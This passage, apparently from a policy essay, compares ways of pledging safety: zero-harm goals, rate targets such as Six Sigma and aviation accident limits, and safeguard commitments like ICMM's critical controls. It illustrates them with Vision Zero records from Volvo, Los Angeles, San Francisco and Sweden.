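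But machines drift as tools wear, so Six Sigma allows for the average to move by 1.5 standard deviations, in this case to 10.015 mm. The nearer limit is then only 4.5 standard deviations away, and about 3.4 shafts per million fall beyond it. The allowance of 1.5 is a convention, and with a drift of 2 standard deviations, 32 shafts per million would fall beyond the limit.

A rate of 3.4 defects per million comes close to Crosby's Zero Defects in practice. A rocket with ten thousand essential parts has almost no chance of being sound if each part is 99.9% reliable, but a 97% chance if the parts meet this rate. With a rate target, engineers can also still count 30 defects per million as worse than 10, whereas under a zero target both are simply failures.

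The factory would have to inspect millions of shafts to confirm a rate of 3.4 per million by counting. Engineers can instead measure a few hundred, find the spread and calculate how many shafts would fall outside the limits. To do this, they have to assume that shafts still follow the normal curve far from the average, where they have no measurements.

### Limits on calculated risk

Risk limits, such as those for nuclear reactors, depend on calculation entirely.

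Suppose a regulator limits the chance of a major release from a plant to one in 100,000 per year. The plant's engineers estimate that a cooling pipe will break once in a hundred years, and that the emergency pump and its backup will each fail one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million per year, a tenth of the limit. Then someone notices that both pumps stand in the same basement, and that one pipe break in a thousand would flood it. The estimate rises to 11 in a million, which is over the limit.

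The plant met the limit in one model and exceeded it in a better one, although nothing at the plant had changed and its accident record was blank in both cases. This is an obvious weakness in a public promise, since a company can meet its risk limit by overlooking the basement. But the engineers also learned from the calculation that moving one pump upstairs would remove about ten-elevenths of the estimated risk, which they could not have learned from a blank accident record.

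The aviation team's 73% was partly a figure of this kind, because it estimated how much past risk the completed projects should have removed. The team needed such estimates because, as GAO had pointed out in 2000, fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any single measure was working. GAO also warned that the causes of past accidents might not predict future ones, and a model built from old crashes has the same weakness. The team later began to analyse incidents and emerging hazards as well.

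People outside the company need to see the model behind a risk limit. If the plant had published only the figure "one in a million", nobody outside could have asked where the pumps were.

### Permission to harm

Defenders of a limit such as two deaths per million journeys can argue that it is a standard for judging managers and doesn't excuse any particular death, even if the company can seem to be claiming a right to those two. Investigators still examine each crash. The airline industry uses both a goal of zero and accident rates. Willie Walsh, the head of IATA, said in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* that "the goal for aviation remains zero", just after reporting that fatal accidents had fallen from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–25.

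The objection is stronger when the limit is far above the actual rate. The US Department of Transportation recorded no airline deaths in fiscal year 2024, a rate of 0.0, but kept its ceiling at 4.4, which would allow dozens of deaths a year, for 2025 and 2026, with the instruction to "maintain" it.

Meeting a ceiling of zero for 2025 would have depended on luck, so it was sensible to set one above zero. But the actual rate had usually been far below 4.4, and even a collision that kills 67 people adds only about 1.6 per 100 million to a five-year average. The department could therefore have set a five-year limit well below 4.4 and had a fair chance of staying under it after a bad crash. Rate targets don't have to lead to complacency, as long as somebody keeps lowering the limit as the record improves.

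### Choosing what to divide by

An organisation can also choose a denominator that makes its safety record look better. In 2000 the Department of Transportation was measuring progress towards the 80% goal per flight hour, while the FAA and the safety team used departures. Most airline accidents happen around take-off or landing, so a long flight is not much more dangerous than a short one. Suppose there is one fatal accident per million flights, whatever their length. If the average flight then goes from two hours to four, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per million hours, although no flight has become safer. GAO recommended using departures for this reason, and officials agreed.

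Six Sigma gives managers even more freedom to choose what counts as an opportunity. The factory with two bad joints in 500 boards had 20 defects per million opportunities. With the same two bad joints, the rate falls to 4 if its managers decide that each joint could go wrong in five ways, which gives 500,000 opportunities, and rises to 4,000 if they count whole boards.

The baseline matters just as much. The airline goal started from a run of terrible years, so a large percentage reduction was easier to achieve. When the FAA switched to a rate target for private flying, it chose a three-year baseline that, according to the White House, included the safest years ever recorded, which made progress harder to show.

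The numerator is also open to dispute. ICAO counted fewer fatal airline accidents in 2025 than in 2024, while IATA counted eight, up from seven. A measure based on deaths can also give almost no weight to other injuries. Turbulence accounted for 0.03 of the 43.9 full planeloads, but it caused the largest share of serious injuries on US airlines. The safety team still set up a group to address it.

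Zero pledges share these problems, because they also depend on who counts as harmed, as the FAA's "uninvolved public" showed. An organisation can reduce these problems by choosing the denominator before the results are in, explaining how it relates to the way the harm happens, and publishing both the numerator and the denominator. If it changes its measure, it can also report the old one alongside the new one for a few years, which would have made the FAA's switch in 2008 much easier to judge. Managers can still distort the results of a sound formula by hiding injuries, but they can do the same under a zero pledge.

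### When activity grows faster than safety

Total harm is the rate multiplied by exposure. If a company halves its rate while its activity triples, harm grows by half, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. More generally, if the rate falls by a fraction c, total harm falls only when activity grows by less than a factor of 1/(1 − c). That factor is 5 for an 80% cut and 2 for a 50% cut.

Air travel is close to the point where passenger growth cancels out the fall in risk per passenger. A risk that halves every ten years falls by about 6.7% a year, which offsets passenger growth of up to 7.2% a year. In 2025 scheduled passenger numbers grew by about 6.4%, according to Mexico Business News' *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025*. If that pace continued, total deaths would barely decline, though each passenger would be steadily safer.

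Whether this is a problem depends on what the extra activity replaces. In Sweden in the early 1990s, driving was far more dangerous per kilometre than flying. If travellers switch from cars to planes, more people may die in the air while fewer die overall, and a ceiling on airline deaths could discourage the safer choice. Passengers also get something for the risk they take, unlike people on the ground under a busy flight path. A lower risk per flight may not reduce the total risk to people on the ground if three times as many aircraft pass overhead.

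The defence is therefore weakest for a fast-growing product that replaces nothing more dangerous and can hurt people who never chose to use it. If its use triples every year, its maker has to cut the rate of harm by two-thirds every year to keep total harm from rising. Such a company could promise a ceiling on the total number of harms as well as a rate. If safety then improved too slowly to offset the growth in use, the company would have to slow its growth or admit it had missed its target.

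## The case for promising safeguards instead of outcomes

Zero pledges and rate targets are both promises about results, and results depend partly on luck. Suppose a company runs twenty mines with identical safeguards, and each has a 5% chance of a fatal accident in any year. On average, one mine a year will have such an accident. Its manager will look worse than the other nineteen although she did nothing differently, and if the company pays bonuses for years without deaths, she will lose hers. Some safety specialists therefore think a company should promise only what it controls, such as bolting every tunnel roof to a stated standard and inspecting it before each shift.

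### Deming's objection

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician and one of the founders of modern quality management, opposed outcome targets of both kinds. In the Deming Institute's *Fourteen Points*, his advice to managers, the tenth point is to eliminate slogans and targets "asking for zero defects", and the eleventh is to eliminate quotas and numerical goals. He reasoned that most causes of poor quality belong to the system and are beyond the workers' power. UTA Pressbooks' *Deming's 14 Points* gives his response to a poster that called a worker's output a self-portrait and asked whether he would sign it. Deming answered no, not if managers give him a defective canvas, the wrong paint and worn-out brushes.

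If damp rods cause a welder's defects and her manager tells her to halve the number of defects, she may be able to do it only by hiding some. Deming associated fear at work with "padded figures". He insisted on measurement but didn't want managers to judge workers by the numbers. He also objected to goals set for other people "without a road map".

His objection applies less well to a promise made by a board of directors, because directors control the system and can buy dry welding rods. It applies again when the directors pass the target down to a foreman who can't. A safeguard commitment is closer to a road map, since it lists what managers will provide. But it can also become a quota if the foreman has to show forty completed inspections a week whether or not anyone had time to look at the equipment.

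### Few injuries and surprising deaths

*Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) is a literature review that tried to explain why injury figures in many industries stop improving near zero, while fatal accidents still surprise the same firms. It partly blames how firms manage safety. Many programmes assume that minor and fatal accidents have the same causes, so preventing cuts and sprains will also prevent deaths. If that is wrong, a firm may investigate every cut while a more serious danger grows elsewhere. Senior managers see the low injury count and conclude that risk is under control. If bonuses and contracts depend on the count, staff also have a reason to withhold bad news. One of the review's examples is the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, where a blowout killed 11 people after six years of supposedly incident-free work.

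Dekker and Pitzer cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, which found a strong negative correlation (−0.82) between incident rates and deaths. They take this to mean that building sites reporting fewer incidents had higher death rates. *Safety Differently*, in the trade magazine SHP, describes the same finding as an industry-wide pattern over 15 years. If that is right, the correlation may be based on only about 15 yearly figures, and other changes over those years could explain it.

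More recent evidence from mining supports a weaker claim, that a low injury rate does not guarantee an absence of deaths. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) is an association of 26 large mining companies. In 2025 its members had their lowest injury rate on record, 2.21 per million hours worked, down from 5.07 in 2012, but 39 workers died (CIM Magazine, *ICMM highlights the need to strengthen critical controls*, 2026). ICMM found no consistent correlation between companies' injury rates and their death rates. Five of the 14 members without a death had above-average injury rates. There were only 28 fatal accidents that year, so a modest link would have been hard to detect. *Five workers die at Implats yet injuries fall* (Lazenby, 2026) reports five deaths at Impala Platinum's South African operations in the quarter to 30 September 2026.

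Dekker and Pitzer are nearly as critical of compliance and paperwork as of injury counts. Two years before Macondo, BP had warned that it had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively. They also cite research which found that written safety policies, record-keeping and incident investigations did little for safety, while support from senior managers, careful choice of subcontractors and workers' involvement did the most. A company could therefore keep a promise to update its safety documents without preventing any injuries or accidents.

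### Laing O'Rourke drops zero harm

The construction company Laing O'Rourke, which had adopted a zero-harm programme called Mission Zero in 2010, acted on these ideas. John Green, later its health and safety director for Europe, spent five years in the Australian business turning the ideas in Sidney Dekker's book *Safety Differently* into site policy, and brought the approach back to Britain in 2015.

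In *Is it time to embrace ‘Safety Differently’?*, Knutt reports Green's reasons. Deaths in the industry had averaged 43 a year over five years and were not falling. Laing O'Rourke's European business, which was two years ahead of the Australian one in applying the older approach, had recorded three deaths in 18 months. Green concluded that zero risk was impossible with human beings. He wanted the company to stop trying to eliminate every accident and start "obsessing about" serious risks, such as lifting and work in confined spaces. Three deaths are too few to show much about a safety policy, which is consistent with Green's own distrust of accident counts.

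Under the new approach, the people doing a dangerous job helped decide how to do it, instead of being given a method by their managers as before. Managers were to study work that went well as well as failures. Green estimated that the company had imposed 70% of its safety bureaucracy on itself, and he wanted to drop any of it that didn't make the work safer. Billy Hare, a professor of construction management, agreed that minor injuries and deaths have different causes, and that spreading effort over every small accident can "take your eye off the ball". He was still waiting to see what would replace zero harm.

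Other safety professionals told SHP that a firm that gives up its zero-harm pledge is accepting some harm to its workers, that clients expect zero, and that minor injuries might surge. In 2016 Shaun Lee, regional secretary of the construction union UCATT, took up the last point, saying that "small injuries are not small concerns for workers" because they can mean lost pay and psychological stress. A roofer who tears a tendon in her hand may lose six weeks' wages even if her employer kept the crane in good order.

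According to Construction Management, the company replied that under Green the Australian business had gone from its worst performer to its best by accident frequency rate. This was an odd defence, since Green had said that low accident rates were no guide to major hazards. But it is relevant to the union's complaint, because a surge in minor injuries would normally push the rate up. It is less clear how much credit the new approach deserves, since by Knutt's account conventional methods had already brought the Australian rate down before Green changed course. The company did not back down, and announced that Andy Sneddon would join from the contractor Vinci that September to run construction safety in Europe under Green.

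The change was meant to prevent deaths, but the accident frequency rate couldn't show whether it was doing so. An outsider also couldn't easily check whether a company was "obsessing about" lifting. A promise to test the overload alarm on every crane once a week would be a safeguard commitment, because a worker could find out whether the company had kept it.

### Critical controls in a coal mine

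ICMM's *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2015) sets out a method that mining companies can use to write such promises. A company first identifies the events that could do the most harm, then lists the *controls* that would prevent each event or limit its effects. From these it picks a few *critical controls*, whose failure would significantly raise the risk even if all the others worked. A control has to be an act, an object or a system that someone can specify and check. Training, supervision and written procedures may help a control to work, but they don't count as controls. For example, a procedure for inspecting a pressure valve doesn't count because it doesn't release pressure itself.

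ICMM's *Critical Control Management Implementation Guide* (2015) follows a fictitious company, East Coast Coal, through the process. One of its hazards is an underground explosion, in which a spark ignites methane or coal dust in the air and the shock wave throws up more dust, which also explodes. The company's working group found more than 60 possible controls for its hazards. One was to keep the picks sharp on the shearer, the machine that cuts coal from the seam, because blunt picks create more friction against the rock and can throw sparks.

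| Part of the commitment | East Coast Coal's version |
|---|---|
| Fatal hazard | Underground fire and coal dust explosion |
| Critical control | Sharp picks on the shearer |
| Standard | Each pick's profile falls between two marks on a template; crews replace any that doesn't |
| Checks | Inspection before every shift, weekly review of the inspection records, monthly review of maintenance |
| Trigger for action | 5% of inspections find picks worn past the limit |
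| Reporting | Line manager to mine manager every week, mine manager to head office every month |

If the mine has eight shearers and works three shifts a day, its crews make 168 inspections a week, and nine bad results would reach the trigger. ICMM suggests responses such as slowing production or shutting down part of the operation. A company that promised such a response would be making a conditional commitment, as some AI developers have done.

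In the guide's story, the line manager finds that one shearer is overdue for inspection and that maintenance on three others is three weeks late because of urgent ventilation repairs. The control gets a red rating and the mine manager hears about it, although nobody has been hurt and the problem wouldn't have shown up in an injury count. It might not have set off the 5% trigger either, because that counts inspections that find blunt picks, and crews can't find blunt picks on a machine they haven't inspected. The company therefore has to promise to carry out the inspections as well as to keep the picks sharp.

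Blunt picks on a shearer may do no harm for months, since the machine also has water sprays to prevent ignition. ICMM therefore warns companies not to treat the absence of accidents as evidence that their controls are working. It is also suspicious of any control that is always rated green, because the reporting may be defective.

A company that promises every control will always meet the standard has made a zero pledge about control failures, and its supervisors have the same reason to hide a blunt pick that they once had for hiding a cut finger. Some of East Coast Coal's staff wanted to discipline people when controls failed. The company decided against any automatic response in the first year to avoid deterring reporting. That is sensible internally, but it gives outsiders little to hold the company to. A public promise could instead commit the company to inspecting on schedule, publishing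 the failures it finds and stopping work when they pass the trigger.

Even then, checking the controls can become an end in itself. In *Preventing Unwanted Events*, Wilkinson, who helped develop the ICMM guidance, draws on visits to ten Queensland mines and quarries and looks for ways to see the state of the controls "without getting bogged down in paperwork".

### When the safeguards work and people still die

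People can still die at a mine that keeps all of these promises. For example, an electrical fault could ignite the gas even when the picks are sharp and the sprays are working. ICMM accepts that its method can't give complete assurance.

ICMM assessed 26 fatal accidents from 2025 and attributed 19 mainly to poor execution of a known control, five to inadequate design, and two to a missing or unidentified control. As a rough estimate, a company could have kept a promise of safeguards in the last seven cases, about a quarter of the total, without preventing the deaths. In the other 19, it would have broken its promise if the promise covered the control in question.

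This estimate is probably too favourable to safeguard commitments. After a death, investigators look for a rule or control that someone failed to apply, and can usually find one. Dekker and Pitzer point out that people also depart from the rules on days when nothing goes wrong, so finding a lapse after an accident doesn't show that it was the cause.

A company can also draw the commitment too narrowly. East Coast Coal included only accidents that could kill at least three people at once, which would normally leave out a bulldozer overturning and killing its driver. Mining Weekly's *ICMM calls for further action as fatalities among members remain relatively high* (2026) reports that 26 of the 39 deaths among members in 2025 happened one at a time, so a commitment with that threshold might have missed up to two-thirds of them. ICMM lets companies set their own threshold and expects them to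 manage smaller accidents by other means. But UCATT's objection is stronger here because the commitment can leave out deaths, not just minor injuries.

Supporters can reply that a count of deaths is even less informative for some hazards. *Mining industry fatality statistics* (Hopkins 2023) discusses the dams that hold back mining waste, one of which collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil in 2019 and killed 270 people. In most years such dams kill nobody at ICMM's member companies, however well or badly the companies maintain them. ICMM reported a downward trend in deaths for 2012–22 by treating 2019 as an exception. With that year included, deaths rose from 360 in the first five years to 459 in the last five. Neither trend would help an engineer judge whether a particular dam is safe. Critical controls fail more often, so a company can count those failures and act before anyone dies.

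Hopkins thinks it still makes sense for companies to track deaths and try to reduce them where a hazard kills people every year, as rockfalls do. ICMM keeps a goal of zero deaths alongside its critical controls.

The death count also tests the safeguards themselves, and the results so far are not encouraging. Deaths among ICMM's members have generally risen since 2021, although the guides came out in 2015. In July 2026 ICMM's chief executive, Rohitesh Dhawan, said that critical controls were "still failing too often", which puts the blame on how companies apply the method. Three months earlier, ICMM had published a new edition of the guidance. *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* (Nkomfe, 2026) describes it as stronger on leadership and on how to verify controls. Companies may also be guarding against the wrong things. They could find out by publishing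 control failures alongside deaths, because if deaths didn't fall when failures did, applying the method better would not solve the problem.

A company can build this test into its commitment by promising to review its list of safeguards after every death, even when all of them worked. Sweden's road designers have a similar duty under Vision Zero. The review matters most where the hazards are new. ICMM's method assumes that the industry already knows most of its major hazards and how to control them, which is reasonable for coal dust after a long history of explosions. A company with an unfamiliar technology can't assume this, and might keep its promises for years before an accident showed that it had chosen the wrong safeguards.

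## Zero by a set date: what happened in cities, cars and hospitals

Anyone can check a pledge of zero deaths by a set year if someone publishes the death counts. Los Angeles and San Francisco had public counts of road deaths, so residents could see that both cities missed their deadlines. Volvo gave journalists no figures when they asked, and said before its deadline that zero deaths by 2020 had never been a target.

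### Volvo

The July 2008 announcement covered anyone killed or injured in a Volvo. According to CarsGuide, Volvo's Anders Eugensson was already using the narrower wording that year, saying that nobody should be seriously injured or killed in a new Volvo. Other descriptions of the pledge also cover people killed or seriously injured by a Volvo, such as pedestrians.

In Swedish data on modern Volvos, a pledge to end deaths "in or by" the cars would cover nearly three times as many deaths as a pledge limited to deaths "in" them. The Swedish Transport Administration investigates every road death in depth, and researchers used its files to estimate how close to zero Volvo could get in Sweden by 2020. They examined 62 cases from 2010 to 2017 that involved at least one modern Volvo, defined as model year 2010 or later and excluding three of the smaller models. In an average year, 2.8 people died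 inside those cars and 5.0 died outside them, including people in other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

For each case, the researchers asked whether the safety equipment on a 2019 Volvo V60 would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. They concluded that it would have prevented almost half of the deaths. Most of the other deaths happened in kinds of crash that an existing system was meant to deal with but wasn't yet good enough to. Only three cases involved a kind of crash that Volvo had no technology for. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes that roads, speed limits and other people's cars stay the same.

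Halving deaths with one new generation of cars would be a great achievement, but Volvo would still be far from keeping its pledge. If deaths inside the cars fell from 2.8 to 1.4 a year, Sweden would have about a one in four chance of a year without any. Volvo also sells cars in many countries with more dangerous roads, so a year without a death worldwide would be much less likely.

By about 2015 Volvo was retreating from its vision. Trevor Rourke, one of its safety experts, told journalists that "freak accidents do happen" and that Volvo saw its trend as "going towards zero", but also that it was "not taking a step back on anything". When the journalists asked how many people had died or been seriously injured in Volvos the year before, the company's experts had no figure, although Volvo says it has counted such casualties worldwide since the 1970s. In the same period, Jan Ivarsson said the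 vision was "not a target". According to CarAdvice, he added that the company did have "targets on every car we deliver". Volvo had not published those targets, so outsiders could not judge it by them.

Volvo Cars later restated the aim without a year, and named speeding, intoxication and distraction as the three remaining "gaps to zero". Torr (2023) reports in *Volvo sticks to zero-fatality safety pledge* that the company then acknowledged no broken promise when it had not reached zero, because it maintained that 2020 was never a firm target. Thomas Broberg, a senior safety adviser, had no regrets, and asked the journalists in the room which of them Volvo should choose to die if it aimed for anything other than zero.

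It's a good question, but it only justifies the target of zero, not the deadline. Volvo could have refused to choose a victim without mentioning 2020. The year made the pledge testable, and Volvo dropped it but kept the rest, so the label that fits is *redefined*.

Volvo did better with a smaller promise, to limit the top speed of all its cars to 180 km/h from 2020. By early 2023 every model in the range had the limit. This is a safeguard commitment, and a customer could check it on an unrestricted stretch of German motorway. The limit will prevent only a small share of deaths, since most fatal crashes happen at lower speeds, but Volvo fully controlled whether it kept the promise.

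### Los Angeles

In August 2015 Mayor Eric Garcetti ordered Los Angeles to eliminate traffic deaths by 2025, with two intermediate goals. About 240 people died on the city's roads that year, according to LAist's *Lack of political will and poor coordination hamper LA goal*, and the annual toll has not fallen below 280 since. LAist counted 303 deaths in 2024 from preliminary police data, while other sources give 302 or 304. In 2025, the deadline year, 290 people died, according to LAist's *Once again, more people were killed in collisions on LA streets*.

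Some of the increase would probably have happened without the pledge. Road deaths nationwide rose by 20% between 2014 and 2024, from 32,744 to an estimated 39,345, according to CBS News' *Cities across U.S. fail to curb traffic deaths*. Cars became larger, and drivers behaved worse during and after the pandemic. But road deaths in Los Angeles rose by more, about 26% between 2015 and 2024, and Matthew Raifman, a transport safety researcher at Berkeley, also found that they grew faster there than nationally.

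The city paid the accounting firm KPMG $500,000 to find out what had gone wrong in the first seven years. KPMG's *Vision Zero Program Independent Evaluation Report* (2023) describes a programme with almost no active management. Garcetti had set up a steering committee, led jointly by the transport department and the police, to coordinate the departments. The committee and the task force below it stopped meeting in 2018, the same year the transport department last revised its action plan. KPMG selected 56 actions that the city had meant to finish by 2017 or 2020 and found about half of them unfinished at the end of 2023.

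The Los Angeles Times' *An audit of L.A.’s program to fix deadly streets* reports that many projects needed several departments and some had no lead agency. A new crossing might need the transport department for the signal and the street-services bureau for the kerb, so each could wait for the other without being at fault.

Lack of money was not the programme's main problem. It had $35.8 million for the 2022–23 financial year, but four of its accounts, including those for traffic signals and for work on the most dangerous streets, had between 56% and 73% of their money unspent. KPMG's interviewees blamed the pandemic, "conflicts of personality" and disagreements over how to run the programme, among other things, and said that enthusiasm at City Hall had faded. Washington's city auditor, Kathleen Patterson, found a different mix of faults in her own city's programme, including low funding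 and inconsistent oversight. Streetsblog's *Vision Zero Under the Microscope* (2023) reports that she also thought starting a programme was the easy part, and that people paid less attention to following through.

By late 2025, the Los Angeles City Administrative Officer (2025) reported more than 7,000 individual improvements on the city's most dangerous streets and 20 miles of redesigned road, but "no real reduction in traffic deaths". The transport department's own review, which LADOT's *Annual Report FY 2024 to 2025* (2026) cites, found fewer collisions where the department had installed such measures. If so, the measures worked but the city built too few of the strong ones, since 20 miles is very little in a city of that size. The finding deserves some caution because engineers tend to choose places that have just had a bad few years, and collisions there would often fall anyway.

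The pledge also gave nobody the power to overrule angry drivers. Mike Bonin, a council member who pushed for road redesigns in his district, faced lawsuits and an attempt to remove him from office, and the city later reversed some of the changes. He told the Los Angeles Times that the council had approved a policy and never carried it out: "A piece of paper is not a program." The promise of zero by 2025 was popular partly because it didn't specify which streets would lose a lane.

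Los Angeles missed both intermediate goals, which should have given the city an early warning, but nothing in the pledge required anyone to respond. KPMG finished its evaluation in December 2023, two years before the deadline, and officials released it in April 2025, with less than nine months left.

The city missed its target of zero and has not claimed otherwise. Its transport department calls zero "an ambitious goal" that "remains the correct one". In late 2025 the council approved recommendations for relaunching the programme.

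Nearby Long Beach is on course to miss its target. Its council said in 2016 that it hoped to eliminate traffic deaths and serious injuries by 2026. LAist's *Long Beach vowed to eliminate deadly crashes* reports that the city had 53 fatal collisions in 2025, the most in more than ten years, and that the public works department's plans "remain unchanged".

### San Francisco

In 2014, San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, called for a plan to "reduce traffic fatalities to zero in the next ten years". The city missed that goal. Mission Local's *S.F. was supposed to have zero traffic deaths by now. What happened?* (2025) reports 49 traffic deaths in 2024, while CBS News reports 42.

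The best figure for traffic deaths in San Francisco is 43. *Vision Zero Traffic Fatalities* (2025), from the city's Department of Public Health, lists each death with its date, place and usually a sentence on what happened. The department excludes eight deaths on freeways, which the state runs, and one at the airport, which is in another county's jurisdiction. Including them would give 52, and no combination of these categories gives 49. The figure of 42 may be an earlier version of the same count, since the city's transport agency, SFMTA, used both 42 and 43 in a single document in January 2026.

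According to the health department's figures, 2024 was the worst year since at least 2005, but a single year is a poor guide when the numbers are this small.

| Period | Deaths on city streets | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2013, before the pledge | 272 | 30.2 |
| 2014–2024, under the pledge | 331 | 30.1 |
| 2025, after the deadline | 25 | 25 |

Eleven years into the pledge, the average number of deaths had barely changed. The comparison is imperfect because the city changed its data sources and now includes some deaths involving trams that the older figures left out. It also doesn't adjust for population, which rose and then fell.

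The supervisors argue, with some justification, that holding steady was an achievement while deaths rose elsewhere. KPMG compared Los Angeles with ten other cities and named San Francisco one of the three most successful, because its death rate fell from 4.52 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 3.58 in 2021. The city would probably have kept a promise to do better than the national trend, but measured against its actual promise of zero, it made no progress.

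The agency's announcement that deaths dropped "by nearly half" in 2025 needs the same caution. With an average of 30 deaths a year, chance will often produce totals between about 25 and 35. The fall from 43 to 25 is mostly a return from an unusually bad year to a fairly good one. Speed cameras may have helped, since SFMTA's *San Francisco Traffic Fatalities Drop by Nearly Half in 2025* reports that they cut speeding by 78% where the city installed them. The city couldn't install them until the state changed its law. The city sponsored a first bill in 2017 and switched the cameras on in March 2025, about three months after the deadline. In 2014 it had therefore pledged an outcome that depended on state lawmakers. Some cities in Texas have even less control, because the state doesn't let them lower their own speed limits.

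In June 2025 the city's civil grand jury, a panel of residents that examines local government, published a report, *Failed Vision*. Its first finding was that the police were failing to enforce traffic laws. Officers wrote more than 120,000 traffic citations in 2014, little more than 4,000 in 2022 and 15,550 in 2024. Police and the mayor's budget director blamed a shortage of officers, but the jury found that the first big drop came in 2016, when the force grew by 6%.

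The jury also found that police technology was outdated, the transport agency did not plan proactively, public outreach was weak and more education was needed. The San Francisco Mayor’s Office (2025) agreed with the findings on police enforcement, technology and education, and partly disagreed with the two that criticised the transport agency. It accepted that police should have a traffic enforcement plan and said the next version would recommend that officers spend 10–20% of their day on traffic enforcement. It declined to have the city controller audit whether police followed the plan, saying the mayor's own public safety chief would oversee it.

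Enforcement did collapse, and that plausibly led to more deaths, but it doesn't explain the pattern of deaths very well. Deaths fell to 20 in 2017, the lowest in the series, a year after the first big drop in citations. The city might have had fewer deaths if it had kept writing tickets, but the yearly figures can't show how many fewer.

San Francisco's original Vision Zero policy expired with its deadline. In June 2025 Walk SF, a pedestrian advocacy group, complained in *Grand Jury urges San Francisco to refocus on Vision Zero* (2025) that the city had had no Vision Zero policy for nearly six months. That September the Board of Supervisors reaffirmed the goals of Vision Zero in the *San Francisco Street Safety Act* (2025) but set no new year for reaching zero. In December Mayor Daniel Lurie added a Street Safety Initiative, which also keeps zero as the goal.

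The deadlines now apply to tasks rather than deaths. The supervisors asked the transport agency for a plan to redesign the most dangerous streets by December 2026, and the police for an enforcement plan by the same month. They also asked for a public dashboard with quarterly updates, and for the county transportation authority to hold an annual hearing on whether the departments have done what the resolution asks. These requests are close to a set of safeguard commitments, and a resident can check each one. But many of them are for plans, and a department can publish an excellent plan without changing any streets.

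SFMTA now describes zero by 2024 as an "aspirational goal" that "was not reached". "Aspirational" is softer than the agency's wording elsewhere in the same document, where it calls the pledge a commitment to eliminate traffic deaths. But the agency admits in the same sentence that it missed the goal, so San Francisco's pledge counts as *missed* rather than redefined. The city then replaced it with a zero pledge that has no date.

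### Places that had a year at zero

A few American cities have gone a full year without a road death. WHYY's *Vision Zero marks a milestone* names Jersey City and Hoboken in New Jersey, and Edina in Minnesota. Hoboken has about 60,000 residents, Edina a little over 50,000 and Jersey City nearly 300,000.

A city's size strongly affects its chance of having a year without road deaths. New York, one of the safer big American cities, had 3.1 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2023. A town of 60,000 with the same rate would average 1.9 deaths a year and have none in about one year out of six. Hoboken or Edina could therefore have reached zero for a year with streets no safer than New York's.

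Jersey City's result is more impressive. At New York's rate, it would average about nine deaths a year, and the chance of a year with none would be roughly one in 8,000. But its zero applied only to streets that the city controls. If those streets normally account for a third of the deaths, the chance rises to 5%, and one such result among the dozens of cities that have adopted Vision Zero would not be remarkable.

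The city's actions are better evidence than the zero itself. Its engineers tested new street layouts with temporary paint and traffic cones so that residents could see changes before they became permanent. Deaths rose slightly the following year, but according to Barkha Patel, the city's director of infrastructure, none happened on a street the city had redesigned. She treated those deaths as information about where to work next, as Vision Zero's designers intended.

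By the same arithmetic, a city that averages 30 deaths a year, as San Francisco did, has essentially no chance of a year without any. To have even a 50% chance, it would have to cut the average by about 98%, to 0.7. A 90% cut would save 27 lives a year but still leave the city with about a 5% chance of a year with no deaths.

### Preventable deaths in hospitals

A hospital that pledges to end preventable deaths by a set year has a harder counting problem than a city that pledges to end road deaths. The rules for counting road deaths are fairly mechanical. San Francisco counts anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash on a public street, except in cases such as suicides and medical emergencies at the wheel. Deciding whether a hospital death was preventable requires judging what would have happened with different care.

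Suppose an 84-year-old woman with heart failure gets an infection from a catheter and dies a week later. One doctor who reviews her notes may think a clean catheter would have saved her, while another may think she would have died that week anyway. If the hospital tells its reviewers to count only deaths that were certainly preventable, its total of preventable deaths will fall even if no patient fares better. The hospital could reach zero by its target date this way, and its managers could still believe they had been honest.

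The hospital can avoid much of this by pledging something staff can count without guessing, such as no operations on the wrong side of the body or no bloodstream infections from catheters. This narrower pledge covers fewer of the patients it might harm, so the hospital should also report its overall death rate. It also helps to have outsiders review the deaths.

### Ceilings on the way to zero

Sweden set no date for reaching zero road deaths, but it aimed to have no more than 270 in 2007. It missed that target, with about 460 people a year dying on its roads around then.

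The European Union had a percentage target in the same period, to halve road deaths between 2001 and 2010. For Sweden this meant at most 250 deaths in 2010. Two years before that deadline, Swedish officials proposed a ceiling of 220 for 2020, only 30 below the 2010 limit. To meet the 2010 limit, they would have had to cut deaths by nearly half in two years, and they seem to have quietly accepted that they would miss it. They chose 2020 partly to match the next round of European targets.

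So a target short of zero doesn't guarantee success either. The reasons Swedish officials gave for missing the 2007 target resemble KPMG's account of Los Angeles. But the Swedish officials then proposed yearly conferences to review the results, along with separate targets for seat belts, emergency braking and other measures. In Los Angeles, the committee that might have reviewed the results had stopped meeting.

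The table gives each dated promise its outcome, including Volvo's speed limit for comparison.

| Promise | Deadline | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo, 2008: "no-one should be killed or injured in a Volvo" | 2020 | Not achieved; the company said it was never a firm target and later restated it without a year | Redefined |
| Volvo: a top speed of 180 km/h for all its cars | From 2020 | On every model by early 2023 | Kept |
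| San Francisco, 2014: cut traffic deaths to zero in ten years | 2024 | 43 deaths on city streets | Missed, then replaced by zero without a date |
| Los Angeles, 2015: eliminate traffic deaths | 2025 | 290 deaths | Missed |
| Long Beach, 2016: a hope of no traffic deaths or serious injuries | 2026 | 53 fatal collisions in 2025 | Almost certain to be missed |
| Sweden: at most 270 road deaths | 2007 | Well above the ceiling | Missed |

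## Zero harm without a date: mining, oil and construction companies

San Francisco now has a goal of zero road deaths with no deadline. Many mining, oil and construction companies have had goals of that kind for much longer. Such a company can have workers die every year for two decades and still truthfully say it aims for zero, because it has no deadline to miss.

Some companies without a deadline for zero harm still measure themselves against it. Anglo American has no date for ending work-related deaths permanently, but it sets a target of zero for each year. Its *Year End Financial Report* (2026) compares the mining group's 2025 results with its targets. Two people died at work that year, so the company marked the target "Not achieved". Its target for recordable injuries was only a lower rate than the year before. The rate fell from 1.57 to 1.26 per million hours worked, and the company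 marked that target "Achieved".

### Anglo American since 2004

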